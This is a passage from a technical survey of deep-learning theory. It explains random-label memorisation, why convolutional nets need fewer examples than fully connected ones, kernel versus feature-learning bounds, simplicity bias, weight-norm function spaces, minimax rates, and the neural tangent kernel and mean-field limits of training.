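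The experiment rules out a family of explanations for good test results. A bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the model class, such as one based on VC dimension, has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels the gap is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large and cannot explain good test results with true labels. Uniform stability fails for the same reason, since it is a property of the training algorithm that does not depend on the labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that random labels also undermine the reply that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class, because the part it reaches evidently includes networks that memorise noise.

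The experiment does not contradict the theorems of classical learning theory. Those theorems give guarantees that hold for every distribution, and a class without such a guarantee can still do well on a particular one. The argument also does not apply to bounds that use the trained weights or the data, because those bounds can differ between the two runs. Networks may still be biased toward simple functions, since even a learner that always returns the shortest program that reproduces its sample could behave as the networks did. It would fit random labels perfectly by returning something close to a list of them, and its test accuracy would be at chance. With true labels, it might find a short rule that works on new pictures.

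Even a network trained on random labels may pick up something useful. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first learned random labels for CIFAR-10 images and then trained on new images. The first stage helped or hurt the second, depending on the settings.

### Convolutional and fully connected networks

Inception and the three-layer fully connected network have about the same number of parameters and fit the training pictures equally well, but their test accuracies are 33 points apart. A fully connected unit has a separate weight for every pixel, while a convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the filter at each position, so expressive power cannot explain the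 difference in accuracy.

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use a symmetry of training to prove that fully connected networks need more data than convolutional ones. Let $R$ be a rotation or reflection of the input space, which mixes pixel values and would make a photograph look like static. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$. If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers, $WR$ has the same distribution as $W$. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the rows of $W$, so applying $R$ to all the inputs transforms the updates in the same way. A fully connected network trained and tested on the scrambled pictures is therefore, on average, exactly as accurate as one trained and tested on the originals, so it makes no use of which pixels are neighbours.

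A small example shows the effect on test error. Each input has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the value of that pixel. Suppose pixel $j$ is zero in every training example. Reflecting pixel $j$ leaves the training set unchanged but swaps the two possible test inputs at that pixel. The network must treat both alike, so it is right half the time on these inputs. With fewer than $d/2$ examples, at least half of the pixels are unseen, so the error is at least $1/4$. A convolutional network that applies a one-pixel filter $w$ and sums the results outputs $w$ times the label, so one example is enough to find the sign of $w$.

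The main theorem uses a more natural task. The inputs are Gaussian with $2d$ coordinates, and the label indicates whether the sum of squares of the first $d$ coordinates exceeds that of the last $d$. Any learner with the rotation symmetry must in effect learn all rotated versions of this rule at once. The rotated rules have $d^2$ degrees of freedom, and each label carries at most one bit, so the learner needs of order $d^2$ examples. A convolutional network can square every coordinate and sum each half. It then has only two output weights and a threshold to learn, so a constant number of examples is enough.

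The constants are known for a related regression task, in which the target is a weighted sum of the squares of $d$ Gaussian inputs, with unknown weights. A fully connected network needs about $(1-\varepsilon)d^2/2$ examples to reduce its squared error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the error from always predicting 0, while a convolutional network needs at most $d$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the fully connected network needs more than four million examples and the convolutional network at most 3,072.

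These theorems cover SGD with or without momentum and weight decay, at any depth and width. They do not cover Adam, which rescales each weight separately and so breaks the rotation symmetry, but Adam still treats shuffled pixels the same as unshuffled ones. Li and colleagues study learners with this property on the task of telling two adjacent bright pixels from two separated by one pixel. Such learners need at least $d/10$ examples to get the average error below $1/4$, or 307 for $d=3{,}072$. A convolutional network learns the task perfectly from 12 examples with a probability of 99.9%.

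Li and colleagues kept real CIFAR-10 pictures but gave each an artificial label, whether its first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than its second. This task suits convolution, and convolutional networks with ten channels consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of hidden units.

### Kernel machines and trained networks

Universal kernels and wide networks both give dense function classes, but a kernel machine cannot adjust the functions it combines. Its output is a weighted sum of $k(x,x_1),\dots,k(x,x_n)$, and these $n$ functions depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. This is a disadvantage when the target depends on only a few unknown directions in input space.

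For example, let the inputs be 100 random bits coded as $\pm1$, and let the label be the product of two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs, and their products are uncorrelated. By Bessel's inequality, the $n$ functions can account for at most a fraction $n/4950$ of a product's mean square, averaged over the pairs. With 1,000 examples, the mean squared error is therefore at least about 0.8 on average for every kernel, compared with 1 for always answering 0. Trying all the pairs would identify the right one from 20 examples with a probability above 99%.

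Training the hidden weights lets a network turn its units towards the relevant inputs. Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that, on one task of this type, a network with weight decay needs on the order of $d$ examples, while the kernel machine that describes training in the nearly linear regime needs on the order of $d^2$. They assumed that the network reaches the minimum of its penalised loss. Also in 2019, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proved a lower bound for all kernels on a family of such tasks.

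Parhi explains the difference through the penalties. A ReLU unit $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ computes the same function if we double $w$ and halve $v$. Among all such rescalings, the smallest value of the weight decay penalty $\tfrac12(v^2+|w|^2)$ is $|v||w|$. Weight decay on a network therefore amounts to penalizing the sum of $|v||w|$ over its units, whereas a kernel machine penalizes the sum of squares of its coefficients. Suppose feature A matches the target exactly and feature B matches it half as well, so the coefficients must satisfy $a+\tfrac12b=1$. Minimizing $a^2+b^2$ gives $a=0.8$, $b=0.4$, which uses both features. Minimizing $|a|+|b|$ gives $a=1$, $b=0$, which uses only A.

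On CIFAR-10, convolutional structure accounts for much more of the accuracy than training the features does. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 update of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, reports that a Gaussian kernel with no regularisation gets 54% of the test pictures right, slightly more than the fully connected networks in the paper's table. If a convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters processes the pictures first, the kernel machine gets 83% right.

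### Small norms

A learner's bias can also come from the training algorithm. In linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

A linear model trained on one example, with input $(1,2)$ and label 5, fits it exactly when its weights satisfy $w_1+2w_2=5$. Every gradient step adds a multiple of $(1,2)$ to the weights, so gradient descent from $(0,0)$ stops at $(1,2)$. This solution has norm 2.24, while $(0,2.5)$ has norm 2.5 and $(5,0)$ has norm 5. For the new input $(1,0)$, the three solutions predict 1, 0 and 5. The solution also depends on the starting point, and gradient descent from $(3,0)$ stops at $(3.4,0.8)$.

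The same argument holds with many examples. The weights remain a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels. Replacing inner products of inputs with a kernel gives the kernel fit. On MNIST, a Gaussian kernel fitted exactly to the labels has a test error of 1.2%, and adding a regularization penalty does not improve it.

A small norm is no guarantee of good predictions, because everything depends on which norm is small. Parhi gives an extreme case: among all functions that fit the data, the one with the smallest average square equals $y_i$ at each $x_i$ and zero everywhere else. It has learned nothing. The norm is also a poor yardstick for comparing models. When Zhang and colleagues passed the MNIST images through a wavelet transform before fitting, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half. (The two norms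 belong to different kernels, so this does not show that small norms are harmful within one model.)

### Slow learning of fast oscillations

Gradient descent also fits some patterns much sooner than others. Consider a linear model of one input on a circle,

$$f(x)=\sum_k \frac{c_k}{k}\cos kx ,$$

which can represent $\cos x+\cos10x$ exactly. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error at frequency $k$ by $1-\eta/k^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate with constants absorbed. With $\eta=0.1$, fifty steps remove 99.5% of the error at frequency 1 and only 5% at frequency 10. If the fast wave is noise, stopping at this point filters it out, and if the fast wave is part of the target, the model misses it.

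Nasim Rahaman and colleagues reported this tendency in ReLU networks in 2019, and the literature calls it *spectral bias*. Many real quantities vary slowly, so the bias seems a natural explanation of why networks do well, but *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* notes that it depends heavily on the activation. Using a hat-shaped activation or encoding the inputs as sines and cosines removes it, and both changes improve performance on some image tasks. Spectral bias is also present in shallow networks, so it can't explain what depth adds.

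### The volume of simple functions

Even random weights produce some functions more often than others. Suppose a network has ten hidden units, each with 20 bits of weights and one more bit that switches the unit on or off. A function that needs only one unit, with specific weights, fixes 30 bits, which are that unit's 20 weight bits and all ten switches. Any of the ten units can be the one used. A function that needs two units with specific weights fixes 50 bits. Counting only these settings, the one-unit function has more than 100,000 times as many as the two-unit function, because the weights of switched-off units can take any value.

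In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether a bias of this kind matters for learning. Their networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units and learned yes/no functions of seven bits. The researchers trained them on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half.

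Mingard and colleagues weakened these networks' preference for simple functions by raising the standard deviation of the random starting weights from 1 to 8. The trained networks then did much worse on simple targets, while both versions did badly on very complex ones. Because the researchers changed the bias but kept the architecture, this is better evidence than a correlation, though the system is tiny.

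The number of functions with complexity $K$, measured in bits, grows as $2^K$. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of any one function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that a random network is more likely to compute one of them.

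The London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Thomas Fink, announces a proof of a similar tendency in an exactly solvable layered system. According to the abstract, depth alone pushes the system towards a state in which an output's probability falls exponentially with its complexity.

If simple functions fill most of the weight space, perhaps gradient descent contributes little, and almost any weights that fit the data would do. This is called the volume hypothesis, and studies had disagreed about it. Random guessing until a network fits did worse than SGD with up to 32 examples, while estimates on much larger samples found random fits about as good. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, looked at the range between. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, each $+1$ or $-1$. Guessing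 is hopeless at that size, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers towards accuracies it has rarely visited. From this they estimated how many networks have each test accuracy among those that fit the sample. Test accuracies on MNIST, in percent, were:

| Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
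| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data accumulate, which is true in percentage points. However, the typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, that ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The architecture clearly accounts for much of the accuracy, since even random fits reach 75% on ten classes, but gradient descent still improves accuracy considerably at these sample sizes.

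### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how these findings are used. In classical theory, a theorem links the size of a model class to the gap between training and test error, and a small class gets the same guarantee whether its functions are simple or complicated. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function that training returns. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for this, and they argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like an established principle.

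The closest thing to such a theorem shows where the assumption enters. Before seeing any data, give every function $f$ a probability $P(f)$. A function with error $e$ fits $n$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-en}$. Adding these probabilities up over all functions gives that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ that fits all the examples has an error of at most

$$\frac{\ln\frac1{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}.$$

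If $P(f)=2^{-20}$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the error is at most 1.7%. The proof works for any $P$, including one that favours bizarre functions. The bound is useful only if $P$ favours the function that fits the data, which depends on the world and isn't guaranteed by the theorem.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the norm of a network's weights amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs. It also notes that a suitably chosen programming language can make any finite data look simple. Parity, for example, can be written in one line of code, but gradient descent cannot find it.

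Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, studied which tasks benefit from the bias of ReLU networks. They searched for the activation function that gave the best validation results, representing it as a chain of about 50 straight pieces and training a network from scratch for each candidate. For image classification, the search found an activation close to a smooth ReLU, which improved results very little. When the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity (say, 7 for a picture of a seven), new and more irregular activations were clearly better, and the trained networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap.

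Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU-like activations by trial and error on popular tasks. If so, the simplicity bias looks universal partly because people designed networks for problems where it works.

### Outside the region

All the density theorems concern a bounded region of inputs, and outside it approximations from different classes can differ greatly. For example, the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of $\sin x$ is within 0.007 of the sine on $[-\pi,\pi]$, but at $x=3\pi$ the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is zero. A sum of Gaussian bumps centred in the interval fades to zero far from it. A ReLU network with one input has finitely many straight pieces, so it is a straight line beyond its last corner. Every straight line is at least 1 away from the sine at points arbitrarily far out, so no ReLU network of any size approximates the sine on the whole line to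 better than 1. A Fourier sum with the right period matches the sine everywhere.

In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), Liu Ziyin, Tilman Hartwig and Masahito Ueda trained networks on values of a sine from a bounded interval. The networks fitted well inside the interval. Beyond it, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, the tanh network levelled off, and the network with activation $x+\sin^2x$ continued the wave. All three activations are non-polynomial, so networks using any of them are universal approximators by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues. The theorem therefore does not distinguish which one continues the wave.

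### Data in place of built-in bias

The disadvantage of a poorly matched bias can be small enough for data to make up. Four million examples, the figure for the fully connected network on the regression task, is a lot compared with 3,072, but large image collections are bigger than that. (For parities on 100 bits, no realistic amount of data would help gradient descent.)

The best-known case is the vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020. It cuts an image into patches, treats them like words in a sentence, and has to learn from data which patches are next to each other. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 300 million images, the largest version reached 88.6% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a large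 convolutional network trained on the same images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias".

Their transformer still had some built-in bias, since it applies the same weights to every patch. Fully connected networks are a harder test of whether data can replace such bias. In 2023, Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann trained large ones on more than ten million labelled pictures, fine-tuned them, and reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues had reached 52% with a fully connected network trained only on CIFAR-10. But on a relabelled version of the ImageNet test, the best of the 2023 networks reached 58%, while the largest vision transformer of 2020 had reached about 91%. Data made up for much of the missing bias on small pictures but far less of it on large ones.

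Part of the replacement comes from altering the training data. Training on random crops and mirror images teaches a network that a shifted cat is still a cat, which convolution builds in. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' Inception network reached 59.8% accuracy without any regularisation and 72.95% with this kind of augmentation alone. In 2021 a team at Facebook used heavy augmentation to train a vision transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1%. Augmentation is also an inductive bias, but designers put it into the training set instead of the architecture.

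Vision transformers have since become a standard choice for the largest image models, such as Meta's DINOv3 (2025), which was trained on 1.7 billion images. But convolution is still valuable at scale. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and the networks matched vision transformers trained with similar computing budgets. The best one reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

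## Stronger theorems proposed in response

Theorists have proposed several properties stronger than density. Most include a bound on the number of examples a learner needs. The few that cover the training algorithm apply to idealised networks.

### Approximation that a sample can reach

Wei, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, build the sample into the definition. In the ordinary sense, a class $F$ approximates a class of targets $\mathcal G$ to accuracy $\varepsilon$ if for every $g$ in $\mathcal G$ some $f$ in $F$ has $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),g(x))]\le\varepsilon$. Wei and colleagues also require that a learner can get such an $f$ from $n$ examples. There has to be a training loss $\bar\ell(f,x,y)$, the same for every target, such that for every $g$ in $\mathcal G$, with probability at least 0.99 over the sample,

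$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bar\ell\big(f,x_i,g(x_i)\big)\quad\text{satisfies}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat f(x),g(x))\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

In words, any $f$ that minimises the training loss on the sample is accurate on the whole distribution. The training loss may depend on the weights of $f$, so it can include a penalty. It must not depend on the target, because a loss that was 0 at a good approximation of $g$ and 1 everywhere else would make data unnecessary.

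PAC learnability only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best member of its class. The class containing just "always yes" and "always no" is PAC learnable, though it approximates almost nothing. A dense class can approximate any target but need not be learnable. The new definition excludes both problems.

For yes/no targets, Wei and colleagues use a training loss based on the *all-layer margin*, the size of the smallest change to the weights that makes the network mislabel $x$. The loss is 1 if the label is already wrong, 0 if the margin is at least $\gamma$, and in between it falls in a straight line. Suppose that for every target some network has a margin of at least $\gamma$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and that the absolute values of its weights add up to at most $\alpha$. Up to logarithmic factors, the sample complexity is then at most of order

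$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{\alpha^2\log p}{\gamma^2}+1\Big),$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. Going from a million parameters to a trillion only doubles $\log p$.

Their first case study is Boolean circuits, which are made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Copying a circuit into a network is easy, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ computes the AND of two bits, but small errors build up from layer to layer. Take a chain of 100 weights, all equal to 1, that multiplies the input 1 and answers "yes" if the result exceeds $1/2$. Lowering every weight by 0.7% brings the product down to 0.495 and flips the answer, so the margin is at most 0.07. Wei and colleagues therefore insert the function

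$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac13)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac23)$$

after each layer. It sends everything above $2/3$ to exactly 1 and everything below $1/3$ to 0, so the answer flips only if some weight in the chain changes by more than $1/3$. The extra layers multiply the depth by a constant. With this repair, the number of examples needed for circuits of size $s$ is polynomial in $s$, and the width of the network enters only through its logarithm.

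The other case study is Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. For machines with $k$ states that stop within $T$ steps, transformers need a number of examples polynomial in $k$, the number of symbols and $\log T$. The transformer produces one output per step of the machine. To find the symbol in the current cell, it uses binary search over the earlier steps to find the last one that wrote there, which takes about $\log T$ layers. Earlier constructions encoded the step number in values that shrink as $T$ grows, so a tiny change in the weights would corrupt them. Wei and colleagues write the step number in binary instead.

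These targets can be identified from fairly little data. A machine with ten states and two symbols has a table of 20 entries with 40 options each, which gives about $10^{32}$ possible tables. By the counting bound in the previous section, a learner that tried every table would get its error below 1% with fewer than 10,000 examples, whatever $T$ is. The theorem further shows that one class of transformers with one training loss does nearly as well.

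Nobody can try $10^{32}$ tables, and minimising the margin loss exactly is also intractable, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They leave optimisation aside because a rigorous analysis is lacking even for networks with one hidden layer. Parity shows how much this omits. A parity of $d$ bits has a circuit with a few gates per bit, so the theorem covers it, yet gradient descent got no further than guessing on 30 bits. (A heuristic version of the margin loss did improve test results in earlier experiments by Wei and Ma.)

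### Weight decay as a penalty on functions

The sample bound above depends on the size of the weights and hardly on their number. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, define a whole space of functions this way. They consider averages over a possibly infinite population $\rho$ of ReLU units,

$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{(a,b,c)\sim\rho}\big[a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x+c)\big],$$

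and define the *Barron norm* $\|f\|$ as the smallest possible average of $|a|(|b|_1+|c|)$ over all populations that produce $f$. Here $|b|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $b$'s coordinates.

By the sampling argument in Barron's proof, some network of $N$ units has a mean squared error of at most $3\|f\|^2/N$, with weights whose average size is at most $2\|f\|$. E and colleagues also prove a converse. If a sequence of networks of any width converges to a continuous function while the average size of their weights stays at or below $Q$, that function has a Barron norm of at most $Q$. So the networks are dense only if their weights may grow without limit. For example, $\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$ is not in Barron space because its slope is infinite at 0, and networks that converge to it must have ever larger weights.

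Limiting the norm also limits the sample. E and colleagues bound how well functions of norm at most $Q$ can match random $\pm1$ labels on $n$ inputs by

$$2Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}} .$$

This quantity, the *Rademacher complexity*, controls the estimation error. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, with 784 inputs, it is about $0.03\,Q$, however many units the network has.

Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, show that ordinary weight decay imposes this kind of limit. For a ReLU network, as the previous section explained, weight decay amounts to penalising the sum of $|v||w|$ over the units. With one input, the unit $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-b)$ is flat on one side of the point $b/w$ and has slope $vw$ on the other, so the slope changes by $|v||w|$ there. If no two units bend at the same point, then

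$$\sum_k|v_k||w_k|=\int|f''(x)|\,dx ,$$

where the integral counts each sudden change of slope at its full size. Weight decay therefore penalises the total amount by which the slope of the function changes. For one full period of a sine wave this total is 4. A triangular spike of height 1 and half-width 0.01 costs 400, since its slope goes from 0 to 100, then to $-100$, then back to 0.

One can then minimise the sample loss plus this penalty over all functions with a finite penalty, rather than only over networks. Parhi and Nowak's *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines* (2020) proved that some solution is a ReLU network with fewer units than examples, plus a linear function. So if training reaches the global minimum, a network with at least as many units as examples and a direct linear link from input to output solves the problem over all those functions.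 With several inputs, the penalty adds up the bending in every direction. Its definition uses the Radon transform, which integrates a function over flat slices and is also the mathematics behind CT scans.

Weight decay can rule out spikes without determining a single function. For example, any function through the points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,4)$ and $(3,9)$ on the parabola $x^2$ has an average slope of 1 on the first interval and 5 on the last, so its slope changes by at least 4. Connecting the points with straight lines achieves exactly 4 and gives 2.5 at $x=1.5$. A function with slope 1 up to $x=1.5$ and slope 5 afterwards also passes through all four points with a total slope change of 4, but its value at $x=1.5$ is 1.5, compared with 2.25 for the parabola. The penalty is the same for both piecewise linear functions.

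*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) analyses targets that depend on $s$ linear combinations of the $d$ inputs, which the learner does not need to know beforehand. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the excess loss is of order $\sqrt d\,n^{-1/(s+3)}$ for these targets, compared with $n^{-1/(d+3)}$ for targets without this structure. The improvement is greatest when there are many inputs. With $d=100$ and $s=2$, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of $2^{103}$ times. A kernel machine built from the same units lacks this advantage, because a single unit generally has an infinite norm in the kernel's function space.

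Bach also shows that the remaining difficulty is computational. With no limit on the number of units, fitting becomes a convex problem that can be solved by repeatedly adding the unit that best matches the remaining error. For step units, finding that unit is NP-hard, even to within a constant factor. Bach did not find a polynomial-time method that kept the sample guarantee, and left open whether one exists.

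The theory is much less complete for deep networks. E and colleagues constructed similar spaces for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) generalised Barron spaces to several layers. But nobody knows exactly which penalty on functions weight decay imposes on a deep network. Parhi notes that it is not even clear whether the resulting space is closed under addition.

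### Error rates for structured targets

Statisticians judge a method by comparing it with the *minimax rate*, the fastest rate at which any method's worst-case error over a class of targets can fall. For targets with $s$ bounded derivatives, the minimax rate for the squared error is the $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ given earlier, so networks can converge faster only by exploiting further structure in the targets.

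Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied targets composed of simpler functions. Suppose that every component has a bounded slope and depends on at most $t$ variables. Sparsely connected deep ReLU networks then achieve a squared error of order

$$n^{-2/(2+t)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a function of eight inputs that combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, $t$ is 2 and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Without the structure it is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four. With 128 inputs, the figures are about $4\times10^{19}$ and still four. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that estimators based on wavelets, a classical family of localised waves, cannot reach the best rate for such targets.

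The networks in this theorem grow with the sample, as in the method of sieves. Their depth increases with $\log n$, and the number of non-zero weights must suit the target's structure. The learner need not know which inputs belong together, but it must find which weights should be non-zero, and the theorem gives no procedure for this. The error bound also includes a term for the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum, and the rate holds only if that term is small.

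Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning*, considered Besov spaces, which contain functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others. Deep networks achieve the minimax rate there, and no linear estimator does as well. A linear estimator, such as kernel ridge regression, predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, using weights that depend only on the inputs. The labels don't affect how much it smooths in each place, so it cannot adapt by smoothing less where the target turns out to be rough. Suzuki also showed that deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target has mixed smoothness. In its simplest form, that assumption bounds a derivative taken once in every input, so the order of the derivative grows with the number of inputs.

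The estimator closest to ordinary practice is the one in Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*: a network with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay. For targets whose total bending is finite, its squared error falls as

$$n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}},\qquad\text{against at best}\qquad n^{-\frac{3}{d+3}}$$

for linear methods, up to logarithms. With 100 inputs, halving the error takes about four times as much data for the network and about 20 billion times as much for the best linear method. This is the most convincing comparison of the group, because one class of targets separates trained networks from kernels and the estimator is one that people use. But it too assumes a global minimum. The class also contains generally smooth functions only if they have about $d+1$ derivatives, though it admits much rougher ones that vary in a few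 directions.

### Theorems that include training

Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem for SGD covers training, but only for networks built to imitate another algorithm. Two other lines of work analyse gradient descent on ordinary layered networks by letting the width tend to infinity.

The *neural tangent kernel* makes exact the near-linearity of very wide networks described earlier. Train with infinitely small steps on the loss $\frac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, and let $r$ be the list of current errors $f(x_i)-y_i$. The chain rule gives

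$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-K r,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

In general $K$ changes with the weights $\theta$. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved in 2018 that, with suitable scaling and random starting weights, $K$ tends to a fixed matrix as the hidden layers widen, and in that limit it stays constant during training. The errors are then $r(t)=e^{-Kt}r(0)$. An error pattern that $K$ multiplies by $\lambda$ shrinks a hundredfold in time $4.6/\lambda$, and if every such $\lambda$ is positive, the training loss goes to zero. In their experiment, which Parhi reproduces, $K$ grew noticeably over 200 steps in a network of width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

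Tangent-kernel theory gives a complete account of training. Apart from the effect of the random start, the final function is the kernel fit with the tangent kernel. This fit is a linear method, so the slow rate $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ for such methods applies to it. Gradient descent provably works in this regime, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the theorems may not explain how networks learn features. An early finite-width version from 2018, by Simon Du and colleagues, needs on the order of $n^6$ units, or $10^{18}$ for a thousand examples, before other factors.

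The *mean-field* limit uses a different scaling,

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

When the sum over units is scaled by $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$, moving every unit by $1/\sqrt N$ changes the output by only about $1/\sqrt N$. To fit the data, the units have to move a distance that does not shrink with the width, so they can turn towards the directions that matter. As $N$ grows, the network can be described by the distribution of its units, and gradient descent becomes a flow of that distribution. Because the output is linear in the distribution, a convex loss is also convex in the distribution, though not in the individual weights.

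Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that if the starting distribution covers all directions and the gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. They assumed infinitely many units and gave no bound on the time. Such a bound would be hard to get in general. With weight decay, the flow minimises the same kind of convex objective that Bach had studied, for which adding a single unit is computationally hard. This suggests that for some data the width or the time must be very large.

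The table compares the four approaches, with the two training limits on separate lines.

| Approach | What it adds to density | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically meaningful approximation | A sample bound in terms of the target's circuit or machine | A way to minimise the training loss |
| Weight-norm spaces | A penalty on functions that matches weight decay, and a sample bound free of the width | How to reach the global minimum; most of the theory for deep networks |
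| Rates for structured targets | Errors close to the best that any method can achieve | How to reach the best fit |
| Tangent-kernel limit | Proof that gradient descent fits the sample | Adapting the features to the labels |
| Mean-field limit | Global minima with units that move | Bounds on width and time |

### What kind of theory to ask for

No theorem in the table covers both the training of a practical deep network and its error on new data. Theorists disagree about whether to keep strengthening such theorems or to aim for something else.

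Wei and colleagues combined approximation with generalisation because they judged generalisation more tractable than optimisation. Parhi recommends studying each method through its function space and an explicit penalty, because without regularisation it is hard to work out which function training will return among those that fit the data. Both approaches give exact statements but assume an ideal minimiser.

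Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that theory should start with the training process. In their account, the field first asked which functions models can represent and then when learning from a finite sample generalises, but deep networks fit and generalise better than the classical answers can guarantee. Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that predicts average behaviour and coarse quantities such as the test error, and prefer accurate predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

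One of their five kinds of evidence is training problems that can be solved exactly, including deep networks without activation functions. The simplest has two weights and the loss $\frac12(1-ab)^2$. If $a=b$ at the start, the product $u=ab$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(1-u).$$

$u$ reaches one half at time 3.5 when it starts at 0.001, and at time 6.9 when it starts at 0.000001. In both cases the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but don't slow the rise that follows. An approximation theorem can't account for the difference in plateau length, because both runs use the same network and end at the same function.

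They also point to simple empirical laws, such as the *edge of stability*. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $c$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta c$, so training diverges if $c$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Classical proofs assume a curvature below this value. In many networks trained on the full sample at every step, the largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. With $\eta=0.01$, one can predict a curvature near 200 before training and then measure it, whereas the bound for circuits, "polynomial in $s$", gives no specific number to check.

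Simon and colleagues expect their mechanics to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. Large parities would presumably be among the failures, and worst-case theorems are better at showing where such limits lie. Data is a harder problem for the programme. The architecture, loss and update rule are known exactly, but Simon and colleagues concede that data distributions have "defied simple characterization". Whether a network's bias suits its task depends on the data, so predicting test error from first principles would require a mathematical description of photographs or text, which nobody has.

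## What density is necessary for, and which arguments it supports

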